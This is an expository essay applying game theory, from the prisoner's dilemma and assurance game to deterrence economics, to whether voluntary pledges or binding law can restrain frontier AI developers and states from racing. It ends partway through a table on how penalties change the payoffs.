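# Voluntary restraint and binding law as different games for AI developers

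## The games, the players and what counts as defection

In an AI race, companies or countries develop artificial intelligence faster than they would if their rivals slowed down. The main competitors are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few others in the United States, with Chinese developers not far behind. Many people at these companies want to be able to slow down, and in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", reprinted in full in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). The signatories saw a real risk that AI would soon improve faster than people can understand or control it. They wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

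Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Economists and political scientists have used it on problems like this since the 1950s. It helps compare two remedies: voluntary restraint, in which developers promise one another to hold back, and binding law, in which a government punishes those who go ahead anyway.

### What developers choose between

Restraint here means that a developer delays, tests or limits a model to its own disadvantage. Defection means going ahead without the delay, test or limit that the developer promised or the law requires. A developer defects if it skips a test for dangerous capabilities to meet a launch date, releases a model before the promised safeguards are ready, or trains a model past a limit it agreed on with its rivals.

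*Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, called for developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause if they found any. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 98 percent agreed at least somewhat that companies should run such tests, and 93 percent that they should pause if the results were bad enough.

Newer proposals concern the speed of the whole field. They usually call for "pacing", which means holding the growth of capabilities to a rate that safety work can match. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lawmakers who wrote three state AI safety laws asked frontier developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders would verify. Under such an agreement, a company would defect by exceeding the agreed pace.

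### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Two developers, A and B, each choose once between restraint and defection, without knowing what the other will do. There are four possible outcomes. A developer's payoff from each is a number that is higher the more the developer likes that outcome, counting profit, safety and anything else it cares about. The payoffs are written R for mutual restraint, T (the "temptation") for defecting alone, P for mutual defection, and S (the "sucker's payoff") for restraining alone.

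The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines a prisoner's dilemma as a game in which T > R > P > S. Here is one with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by restraining itself and 2 by defecting. Defection is therefore A's dominant move, meaning its best move whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 2 when both could have had 3. Mutual defection is also the only equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. A company that switched to restraint there would fall from 2 to 0. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, since either company could raise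 its payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting.

The assurance game comes from exchanging two of these numbers, so that R = 4 and T = 3.

| Assurance game | B restrains | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A now does better by restraining if it expects B to restrain (4 against 3), but still does better by defecting if it expects B to defect (2 against 0). Neither move is dominant, and the game has two equilibria, one where both companies restrain and one where both defect. Both prefer the first, but they could end up in the second if either doubts the other.

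Philosophers often call this game the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a deer only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, who traced the game's history in *The Stag Hunt* (2001), credits the name "assurance game" to the economist Amartya Sen. He argues that a rational player's choice in this game depends on trust, which has no bearing on a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

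The table also fixes how much trust. Let p be the probability, in A's eyes, that B will restrain. Restraint then earns A 4p on average, and defection earns it 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint comes out ahead only if p is above two-thirds. A company that thought its rival equally likely to do either would defect, even though mutual restraint is the outcome it likes best. (For this calculation the sizes of the numbers matter. For the reasoning about dominant moves only their order does.)

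Restraint is harder to sustain with more players. If restraint is worthwhile only when every rival also holds back, and a developer has four rivals that are each independently 90 percent likely to do so, the chance that all four will is about 66 percent. This is just under the two-thirds chance the developer needs to justify restraint.

Journalists usually describe the developers' position as a prisoner's dilemma, but the argument Axios (2026) gave for that label also fits the assurance game. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called the position a "classic" case because everyone may be safer if all slow down together (R above P), while anyone who slows alone risks defeat (P above S). The games differ in whether T is above R, that is, whether a developer that was certain its rivals had all slowed down would still want to press on. The employees who signed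 "Pacing the Frontier" described the pressure against slowing alone, which leaves this question open. Estimates of the answer depend heavily on how dangerous a developer thinks its own model would be.

### What a pledge can change and what a law can change

An unenforced pledge of restraint by A leaves the payoffs in the tables unchanged and can only affect what B expects A to do. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, this achieves nothing, because B does better by defecting whatever it expects. In the assurance game, a pledge could be enough to bring about mutual restraint, provided that B believes it.

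The game theorist Robert Aumann gave a reason why B perhaps should not trust A's promise to restrain. Even if A secretly plans to defect, it wants B to restrain, because A then gets 3 instead of 2. A therefore has a motive to promise restraint whatever it intends, and B learns nothing from the promise.

Experimenters have tested this with students playing for small sums, and the results are mixed. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, had players in Manchester announce their intentions by computer before they moved. In a game where a defector earned the same whatever the other player did, people who promised to cooperate did so 87 percent of the time. When the experimenters changed the payoffs so that a defector gained from the other's cooperation, as in the assurance table above, the figure fell to 45 percent. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap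 Talk*, found higher rates in Barcelona, where one player in each pair sent the other a handwritten note. Senders kept 94 percent of their promises to cooperate across three assurance games with the feature that worried Aumann, and 89 percent with the Manchester payoffs. Nobody has settled why the results differ so much, though the handwriting and the one-way messages may both have helped.

Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma, in which senders promised to cooperate 79 percent of the time and kept about one promise in ten. In the assurance game where players needed the same two-thirds confidence in each other's cooperation as in the table above, notes raised cooperation from 40 percent of moves to 90 percent. Student behaviour is a poor guide to how often a company with billions at stake would keep its word. It is better evidence that the same kind of promise can be very useful in an assurance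 game and almost useless in a prisoner's dilemma.

Timing mattered too. When Charness had senders choose their move before writing the note, only 57 percent of those who promised to cooperate had chosen to do so. A developer that signs a pledge after planning its next training run is in a similar position, so its pledge may be a similarly unreliable sign of what it will do.

Developers meet again with every new model, and repetition can help where a single promise fails. Skyrms works through a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a constant 60 percent chance of another round. Players either defect every time or cooperate until the other side defects and then never cooperate again. Over the whole series, two conditional cooperators average 7.5 each. A constant defector facing a conditional cooperator averages 7, while the cooperator gets 4. Two constant defectors get 5 each.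 Those totals form an assurance game. Repetition has this effect only if rivals can see a defection and another round is likely enough, which with these payoffs means a chance of at least one half. A developer that expected the next model to give it a decisive lead might not count on another round.

A law changes the payoffs directly. If the authorities catch and punish a violator with probability q, and the penalty is F, then a defector faces an expected penalty of q times F. This lowers T and P, the two payoffs for defecting, and leaves R and S unchanged. A large enough deduction turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and a larger one can make restraint the dominant move. Bruns (2018) describes the same progression in general terms, with changes in the ranking of outcomes turning a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt and then into a game with no conflict. A government can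 also use a stop order, which blocks, restricts or withdraws a model instead of penalizing the violation, and so takes away some of what the developer hoped to gain.

The law also changes expectations, since A knows that B faces the same penalty. This second effect can matter as much as the first. A contributor to the *ISSA Proceedings 2010* argues that the usual remedies for a prisoner's dilemma, including Thomas Hobbes' idea that people should appoint an authority to punish defectors, leave real people in an assurance game. If that is right, developers under a law with moderate penalties still need some confidence that their rivals will comply, and visible enforcement is one way to provide it.

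### Races between companies and races between states

All of this assumes that an authority can punish the players. Companies under one government have such an authority. Fortune (2026) reported that US export controls had kept Anthropic models suspended for weeks, and that OpenAI's rollout of GPT-5.6 had been delayed. The same government can also hinder voluntary restraint. Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to, and Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an antitrust case may deter AI companies from cooperating on safety even when the benefits are plain.

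States have no such authority over them. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) starts from the fact that governments cannot hand final control of their conduct to anyone else, so they cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises. They sometimes cooperate through treaties, reciprocity and repeated dealings, but each has to judge the others' good faith for itself.

The United States and China are at an early stage of cooperation on AI. At a Washington summit in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, though Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs. In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military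 AI*, reported that neither government had explained how that would work. Talks and channels like these may build some assurance, but they carry no penalty.

The two races are also connected. A US law could settle the game among American companies while leaving the United States restraining itself alone in the game between states. Axios reports that American developers and policymakers worry that a slowdown at home would hand the lead to China. The small number of serious players in the race between states should help somewhat, since Oye finds that cooperation gets harder as the number of players grows. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed "Pacing the Frontier", thought that the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

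### Chicken, deadlock and the open questions

Chicken is one of two other games that could fit. Its payoffs rank T above R, R above S, and S above P, so mutual defection is the worst outcome for everyone. The name comes from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. AI developers would be playing chicken if a race among all of them were so dangerous that a company would rather hold back alone than join in. Each company would then hold back against a rival determined to race and defect against a cautious one, so all of them would have a reason to look determined.

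In a deadlock, the players prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so they have no shared interest for a pledge to protect. Oye adds that one player with this preference is enough to rule out a mutual gain, and cites the political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning to check for deadlock before asking why the parties to a conflict failed to cooperate. A law could still impose restraint, but it would override what the developers want instead of helping them get it.

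The evidence on whether the AI race is a deadlock is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" as companies, which counts against a deadlock. But the signatories asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. They made up only about 4 percent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, by a count that Mowshowitz quotes, and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, was notably absent. Investors may well prefer the race, since roughly 40 percent of the US stock market is tied to AI, according to Axios.

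The first question is which of these games developers play when no law binds them, because that determines whether a pledge could ever hold. The second is how large the expected penalty must be before a developer that could gain by defecting restrains itself.

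## Models of voluntary restraint: prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

The oldest formal model of the AI race, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), does not include a government. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can gain speed by giving up safety. Most later models keep this trade-off but differ in how bad a disaster can be and how much rivals can observe about one another. Whether careful developers can remain careful and still compete depends largely on those two things.

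### The first race model

Each team in the 2013 model has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster and every team gets 0. If it works, the winner gets 1 and the losers get 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. When e is 0, teams do not care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

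When the teams know nobody's skill, including their own, they all choose the same safety level in equilibrium. With n teams and enmity e between them, that level is μ/(ne), capped at 1, which is full safety. If e = 1 and μ = 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and disaster follows half the time, while five teams face disaster 80 percent of the time. Halving the enmity in the two-team case leads both teams to choose full safety.

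The two hostile teams face something close to a prisoner's dilemma. Each would get an average payoff of 0.5 if both took every precaution, but gets only 0.25 in equilibrium. Mutual care does not last, because a team whose rival took every precaution could raise its average payoff to about 0.54 by cutting its safety level to 0.82.

If the same two teams know each other's skill, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two-thirds, because a leading team with a close rival has good reason to take fewer precautions. But the teams in this model choose only once, so they cannot respond to each other's precautions. In later models where teams can respond, openness usually helps.

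Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster is never worse for a team than the worst possible defeat. This is a strong assumption for a technology whose makers have warned of human extinction, and it makes racing more likely in the model.

### The RAND model

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, later modelled the race as a single choice by each of two countries. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that exactly one country will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country either shows restraint by developing at a baseline rate or defects by neglecting risk to develop faster.

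If both countries restrain themselves or both accelerate, each has an even chance of coming first. A country that restrains itself while the other accelerates has a lower chance, x. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm, c, which represents catastrophes such as loss of control over the AI or a war between great powers.

Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and x is one quarter. The payoffs then depend on c as follows.

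| Outcome for one country | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain (R) | 6 | 6 |
| It defects alone (T) | 7 | 5 |
| Both defect (P) | 5 | 3 |
| It restrains alone (S) | 3 | 1 |

The RAND model can be either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, although the paper's title names only one of them. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from one half to three-quarters. If the two prizes differ by 8, that extra quarter of a chance is worth 2. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if the loss from the catastrophe is less than 2, and an assurance game if it is more. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if (½ − x) times the difference between the prizes is greater than c, where x is the slower country's chance of coming first and c is the loss from the catastrophe.

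The countries also need to trust each other. With c = 3, restraint is the better choice only if a country thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to restrain itself too. In general, this probability must exceed the gain from accelerating alone divided by c, which here is 2/3. If the catastrophe is only just bad enough to end the prisoner's dilemma, each country has to be almost certain that the other will restrain itself.

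Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large c is, because of the assumption that the first country to accelerate brings on the whole cost and the second adds nothing to the danger. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations. In the example, if the second country added more than 2 to the cost, it would do better to hold back. The game would then be chicken when c = 1, and restraint would be the dominant move when c = 3.

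The paper also considers a longer race, in which the countries choose again each round and AGI may arrive in any of them. Rounds without AGI still bring some benefit, because partial progress is useful. If each country commits to one course until AGI arrives, mutual restraint can hold even with c = 1, provided that in the rounds before AGI a country gains more from restraint than it would by accelerating alone. The difference has to be at least 0.11 a round if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, and at least 1 if the chance is 50 percent. This condition looks hard for companies to meet, since a developer that releases better models sooner than its rivals would normally earn more.

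The threat of a "grim trigger", the strategy Skyrms's conditional cooperators followed, works better. Under this strategy, one defection ends restraint for good. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, the threat can sustain restraint as long as each country does better per round when both hold back than when both accelerate, even if it would do best by accelerating alone. The threat weakens as AGI comes closer, because a defector loses the benefits of mutual restraint in future rounds, and fewer of those rounds are left. If both countries know which round will be the last, the threat fails completely. Neither has a reason to hold back in that round, so neither has one in the round before, and so on back to the start.

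### How dangerous AI must be for the game to change

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, has the simplest test for telling the two games apart. It is a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that AGI differs from nuclear weapons because nobody can build it and then refrain from using it. A country that waits would have nothing left to retaliate with, so Ash thought deterrence could work only if the probability of disaster were "well north of 50%".

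If neither side builds a superintelligent AI, both get a payoff of zero. If one side builds it and keeps control, that side gains W and the other loses the same amount. If the builder loses control, both get D, a large negative number. The probability of losing control is m. If both sides race, each has an even chance of winning, and only the winner's AI affects the payoffs. The last two columns use W = 10 and D = −90, so losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good.

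| Outcome for one side | Expected payoff | m = 5% | m = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause (R) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone (T) | (1 − m)W + mD | 5 | −10 |
| Both race (P) | mD | −4.5 | −18 |
| It pauses alone (S) | −(1 − m)W + mD | −14 | −26 |

In the third row the possible gain of W and the possible loss of W cancel out, which leaves only the risk of disaster. R is always above P, and P is always above S. The one comparison that can change is between T and R. Racing alone is worse than pausing together when m times the size of D is greater than (1 − m) times W, and rearranging this gives

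m > W / (W + |D|).

With these numbers the crossover is 10 / (10 + 90), or 10 percent. The race is a prisoner's dilemma below the crossover and an assurance game above it. If disaster were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the crossover would be 1 percent. Ash's 50 percent is correct only if disaster is no worse than winning is good. According to the post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10 percent or more, which would put them at or above the crossover if they thought disaster was at least nine times as bad as winning is good.

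A developer that puts the risk just above the crossover still needs to be highly confident that its rival will pause before it pauses itself. At a risk of 12 percent, it needs to be 81 percent confident. The required confidence falls to 50 percent at a risk of about 18 percent, and to 44 percent at a risk of 20 percent.

The post also points out that the loser's payoff does not appear in the formula, so fear of defeat can never turn the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Fear of defeat still makes restraint harder, however. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, a developer that put the risk at 20 percent would need 62 percent confidence instead of 44. Ash's worry about being caught defenceless is therefore a reason to demand more trust before pausing, but not to race against a rival that has certainly paused.

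### Testing the assumptions

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, disputes a common reason for calling the race a prisoner's dilemma, which is that developers are visibly racing. Grace argues that this behavior doesn't show that racing is in their interest, and compares the developers to cities that hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Developers would race in a prisoner's dilemma, but they would also race in an assurance game if they distrusted each other, or in any game if they misjudged the danger. Racing also doesn't show that they expect AGI to be good for them. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

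In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing seem to have in mind and dispute its payoffs. They think advocates overrate the benefits of winning and underrate the risks of haste. They add that racing makes opponents more likely to race, an effect that a game where both sides move once and at the same time cannot represent.

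The crossover formula assumes that whoever builds a superintelligent AI first can stop any later one from doing harm. If that is wrong, a second racer adds to the danger. Suppose that both AIs get built, that each independently has probability m of causing a disaster, and that disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. The crossover stays at 10 percent, but when m is above 11 percent, a developer does better to pause even if its rival races, so restraint doesn't require trust. The situation is an assurance game only when m is between 10 and 11 percent. The truth could lie anywhere between this case and the one the formula assumes, depending on how well the first AI could protect the world from the second.

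The 10 percent crossover assumes that developers lose nothing by pausing together. A commenter on the post noted that building superintelligence quickly could determine whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever. A leader who thought this way would count a pause as a loss. If the loss from pausing together were as large as the gain from winning, the crossover would rise to 20 percent.

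Real developers disagree about the risk, whereas RAND's countries share one assessment of the danger and the two sides in the LessWrong post share one value of m. Suppose that one developer puts the risk at 5 percent and its rival puts it at 20 percent, and that each knows the other's view. The optimist races whatever the pessimist does. The pessimist would have paused alongside a rival that paused, but it now expects a race, and by its own estimate it loses 18 by joining in and 26 by staying out. So both race. A single optimist is enough to undo the assurance game, and the chance of having one rises with the number of developers at the frontier.

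A developer may not bear the full loss from a disaster, because a company can lose no more than it is worth, while everyone else could lose far more. A company that considered a disaster only as bad as winning is good would want to race alone at any risk of disaster up to 50 percent. If it counted the whole public loss, and that loss was nine times its gain, the limit would fall to 10 percent. Executives and employees presumably care about more than the share price, so real companies may fall between these two limits.

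*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the two sides are equally strong. In its model of two states, a state that races accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe in return for speed, while one that pauses accepts no risk and can still win later. If the winner takes all and uncertainty about the technology is moderate, the paper's formulas imply that two equally strong rivals both race when a catastrophe is less than 0.76 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 0.76 and 2.16, they are in an assurance game. Above 2.16, each pauses whatever the other does.

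In another case, one state has enough of a lead to win 82 percent of the time when both make the same choice, and catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good. The leader pauses even if the laggard races, since it will probably win anyway and would prefer to win safely. The laggard races because the leader's caution gives it the best chance of catching up. It would join the pause only if catastrophe were about 1.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". It suggests that a pledge among the leading AI companies could fail because a developer in third or fourth place keeps racing.

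### A race in which firms can change speed

In all the models so far except RAND's longer race, developers make one choice and cannot change it later. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026, the economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia model firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Their model has three parts.

*Capability and safety.* Each of two firms picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions are ready for, and it rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A firm that races eventually passes the threshold. A firm at the threshold that moves at speed g stays level with it, which is called pacing.

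Disaster cannot happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can happen at any moment, at a rate called the hazard. The hazard stays the same or rises as the firm gets further ahead of safety. A disaster ends both firms' profits forever.

Each firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability advances, with α larger than β. The firms care only about profit and discount future profits at a constant rate.

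If two firms are side by side at the threshold and both race, their profits grow at rate α − β. If both pace, profits grow at g times that rate. Pacing together gives up (1 − g)(α − β) of growth but removes the risk of disaster. To compare the two, Fudenberg and Koh define an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the race's changing hazard. When the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing together is worth more than pacing together.

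A firm sacrifices more when it slows down alone. If a firm slightly ahead of its rival paces while the rival races regardless, the leader gives up (1 − g)α of growth, and the rival keeps advancing and reducing the leader's profit. The leader gains some safety until the rival catches up, because the risk depends only on the more capable firm. Pacing is therefore worthwhile only if the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α.

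These two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions. Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium and a policy of always racing is not. (These are equilibria in which firms respond only to the current levels of capability and safety, not to how they got there.)

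In Fudenberg and Koh's worked example, α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9 and the discount rate is 3. If the firms discount profits at 30 percent a year, one unit of time is ten years. Their profits then grow by about 10 percent a year if they race side by side and by 5 percent if they pace. The cutoffs are hazards of 5 and 10 percent a year, and the effective hazard is 9 percent.

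Pacing together is then worth 4.0 years of current profit to each firm, and racing together is worth about 3.4, so both firms would rather pace. But a leader with a small head start over a determined racer does better by racing straight away, which earns it 3.45 years of profit, than by slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing again, which earns it 3.40. Neither firm can bring about joint pacing alone, although joint pacing would be stable if they reached it. This is the assurance game again, now in a race where each firm can watch the other and respond.

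The region below the lower cutoff is a deadlock, though it is easily mistaken for a prisoner's dilemma. Racing may still be terrible for everyone else, because the model counts a disaster only as lost profit. Two firms that would give up ten percentage points of yearly growth by pacing would not prefer it until they saw a hazard of about 10 percent a year, which most people would consider an appalling risk. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to support if they took some account of the wider losses.

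Faster safety research helps, partly because pacing then requires less delay. If the threshold rose at nine-tenths of full speed in the same example, the cutoffs would fall to 1 and 2 percent a year. Greater patience also helps if the hazard rises during the race, since the worst risks come late.

Restraint is less attractive when it starts late, however, because firms already past the threshold have to stop advancing until safety catches up, and the danger continues while they wait. If the hazard above the threshold were a constant 9 percent a year, two firms that had raced about 15 months past it would have to wait another 15 months. Firms that had raced further than that would rather keep racing forever, even though they would have preferred to pace from the start.

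The grim trigger also works here, with permanent racing as the punishment. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat can sustain permanent pacing whenever pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together. If its rival spots the cheating immediately, a cheater gains no lead and only swaps 4.0 years of profit for 3.4. The limit on the hazard makes the threat believable. Above that limit, a firm that had promised to punish cheating by racing might prefer not to do so.

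### When rivals cannot see each other's models

The threat depends on a firm noticing that its rival has sped up. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and rivals may learn what those models can do only at release. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to the model as a fixed lag. A new capability stays hidden, earns no profit and creates no risk until the firm deploys it.

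A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing can now build a lead until its rival finds out. The rival then starts racing too, but since both are now at full speed, the cheater keeps its lead for good. A longer detection lag therefore means a larger lead and a stronger temptation to cheat.

The damage from secrecy depends on the risk and is greatest when pacing is only slightly better than racing. With the worked example's numbers and a constant hazard of 9 percent a year, pacing can be sustained with a lag of up to about six years, far longer than companies are likely to keep a model to themselves. With a hazard of 5.5 percent, just above the lower cutoff, it can be sustained only if the lag is no longer than about five months.

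If the lag is too long, the firms are in something like a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be better off pacing, but each gains by cheating while the other paces. Unlike the crossover in the LessWrong post, this boundary can move without anyone changing their mind about the danger. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a firm could shorten or remove the lag by letting an outside evaluator work inside the firm and report on its unreleased models.

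This is nearly the reverse of what Armstrong and colleagues found about information. The results differ because of what the developers learn and when they learn it. In the 2013 model, teams learn how close their rivals are before making a single choice, and they have more incentive to take risks if the race is close. In the 2026 model, firms learn whether their rivals are keeping to the agreed pace while there is still time to respond. An outside evaluator could supply both kinds of information, so it may matter a good deal whether its reports reveal how advanced a company's models are or only whether the company is keeping to the agreed pace.

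*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, looks at trust more directly. It assumes that a firm that stops can never start again. When the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If each firm can immediately see the other stop, they never race past a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too. That point can come quite late. In one example, the latest stopping date moves from about 1.0 to 3.5 as market share becomes more sensitive to having the better technology, and the hazard at that date rises from 0.3 to 0.8.

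If each firm takes long enough to learn that the other has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Such equilibria can also arise when, as Fudenberg and Koh suppose, each firm thinks its rival might be a "crazy type" that will never stop. When firms have little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

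Faster detection is not always better here. Each firm would prefer to stop second, since it gains a little capability while its rival stands still. When detection is fast, a firm loses little by waiting for the other to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, this can eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once. Even faster detection restores that equilibrium.

### What this means for pledges

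An unenforced pledge can fail because of a deadlock or a prisoner's dilemma, and the remedies differ. Evidence that AI is more dangerous than developers thought could end a deadlock. Better monitoring would not, but it could end a prisoner's dilemma that exists only because developers hide their models from each other.

A developer's willingness to sign is weak evidence of which game it is in, for the reason Aumann gave, and so are its executives' public statements. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei said that he would prefer it as well. Taken at face value, both men prefer mutual restraint to defecting alone, which would make the race an assurance game for their companies. Amodei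 added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get, but he might say that in either game.

Where racing and pacing are both equilibria, a pledge can determine which one developers settle on if they find it believable enough. In the example where disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a developer that puts the risk of disaster at 12 percent would need a level of confidence in the pledge that is hard to achieve with a signature alone. Abraham and colleagues conclude that, for restraint to work, each side must be able to verify what the other is doing. A pledge that opened unreleased models to inspection would help more than a declaration of intent, because it would shorten the time in which a cheater could build a lead.

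The pledge would probably also have to be conditional, with each developer promising to pace only as long as the others do. This amounts to the grim trigger, which is fragile because real developers, unlike the firms in the models, could mistake an honest rival for a cheater. Under a strict grim trigger, one such mistake would start a permanent race. A pledge that gave developers time to investigate and a way to resume pacing would survive more mistakes, but it would also give a real cheater longer to get ahead.

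When the danger is great enough, developers can keep a pledge of restraint without outside enforcement, because breaking it would be against their own interests. The pledge is still useful because real developers, unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, do not know exactly where the safety threshold is. They would have to agree on which capabilities are too dangerous for current safeguards and how to test for them. Mutual racing is also harder to rule out than the three regions suggest. Fudenberg and Koh show that when firms can hide their newest models for any length of time, racing together remains an equilibrium however high the risk, because a firm that is level with a racing rival cannot hold back the frontier by slowing down alone.

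## The theory of penalties: when breaking the law becomes the losing move

When every developer expects the others to race, a pledge cannot rule out a race, but a law can if its penalty is large enough compared with what a developer gains by racing. Economists have long asked how large that penalty must be. Jeremy Bentham worked out much of the answer in the eighteenth century, and Gary Becker revived the subject in 1968 with an article that economists still build on.

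### The deterrence condition

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974 reprint) treats lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice. People break a law if they expect to gain more from doing so than from putting the same time and money into something else. In this theory, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits.

The law deters a company that cares only about its average result if the expected penalty qF, the chance of punishment q multiplied by the fine F, is greater than the gain from the violation. A developer that could earn an extra $1 billion by skipping a safety test, and that had a one-in-four chance of punishment, would comply only if the fine were more than $4 billion.

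By this formula, a government could punish half as many violators, double the fine and deter just as well. Catching violators costs money, while a fine only transfers it. Becker therefore found that the cheapest way to deter people who are indifferent to risk is a very small chance of a very large fine. But real offenders seem to respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size, which in Becker's model means that they like risk. Founders who have staked their companies on superintelligence may well like risk too. If so, a rare but enormous fine would deter them less than a smaller, likelier fine with the same average cost.

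*Law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008), a survey of the field, bases the ideal fine on the harm a violation causes, divided by the chance of punishment, instead of on the violator's gain. If skipping a test did $2 billion of expected harm and the chance of punishment was one in four, the fine would be $8 billion and the expected penalty $2 billion. A company that stood to gain $1 billion would comply, while one that stood to gain $3 billion would break the rule. Polinsky and Shavell consider this the right result because the second company gains more than others lose. To secure restraint from every developer, a law has to set the expected penalty above the largest gain any of them could make by breaking it.

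### Two thresholds

In a race, how much a company gains by breaking the law depends on what its rival does. The gain is T − R if the rival complies and P − S if the rival breaks the law too. If the expected penalty exceeds T − R, mutual compliance is an equilibrium, because neither company gains by being the only violator. If the penalty exceeds P − S, a company does better to comply even when its rival doesn't. If it exceeds both, compliance is the dominant strategy, and neither company has to trust the other to comply.

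The table applies an expected penalty of 1.5 to two prisoner's dilemmas. The one with T = 4 has the payoffs used earlier (4, 3, 2 and 0). The other has a higher payoff for violating alone (T = 5) and a lower payoff for mutual violation (P = 1).

| Outcome for one company | T = 4 game | T = 4 game with penalty | T = 5 game | T = 5 game with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply (R) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
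| It violates alone (T) | 4 | 2.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Both violate (P) | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| It complies alone (S) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

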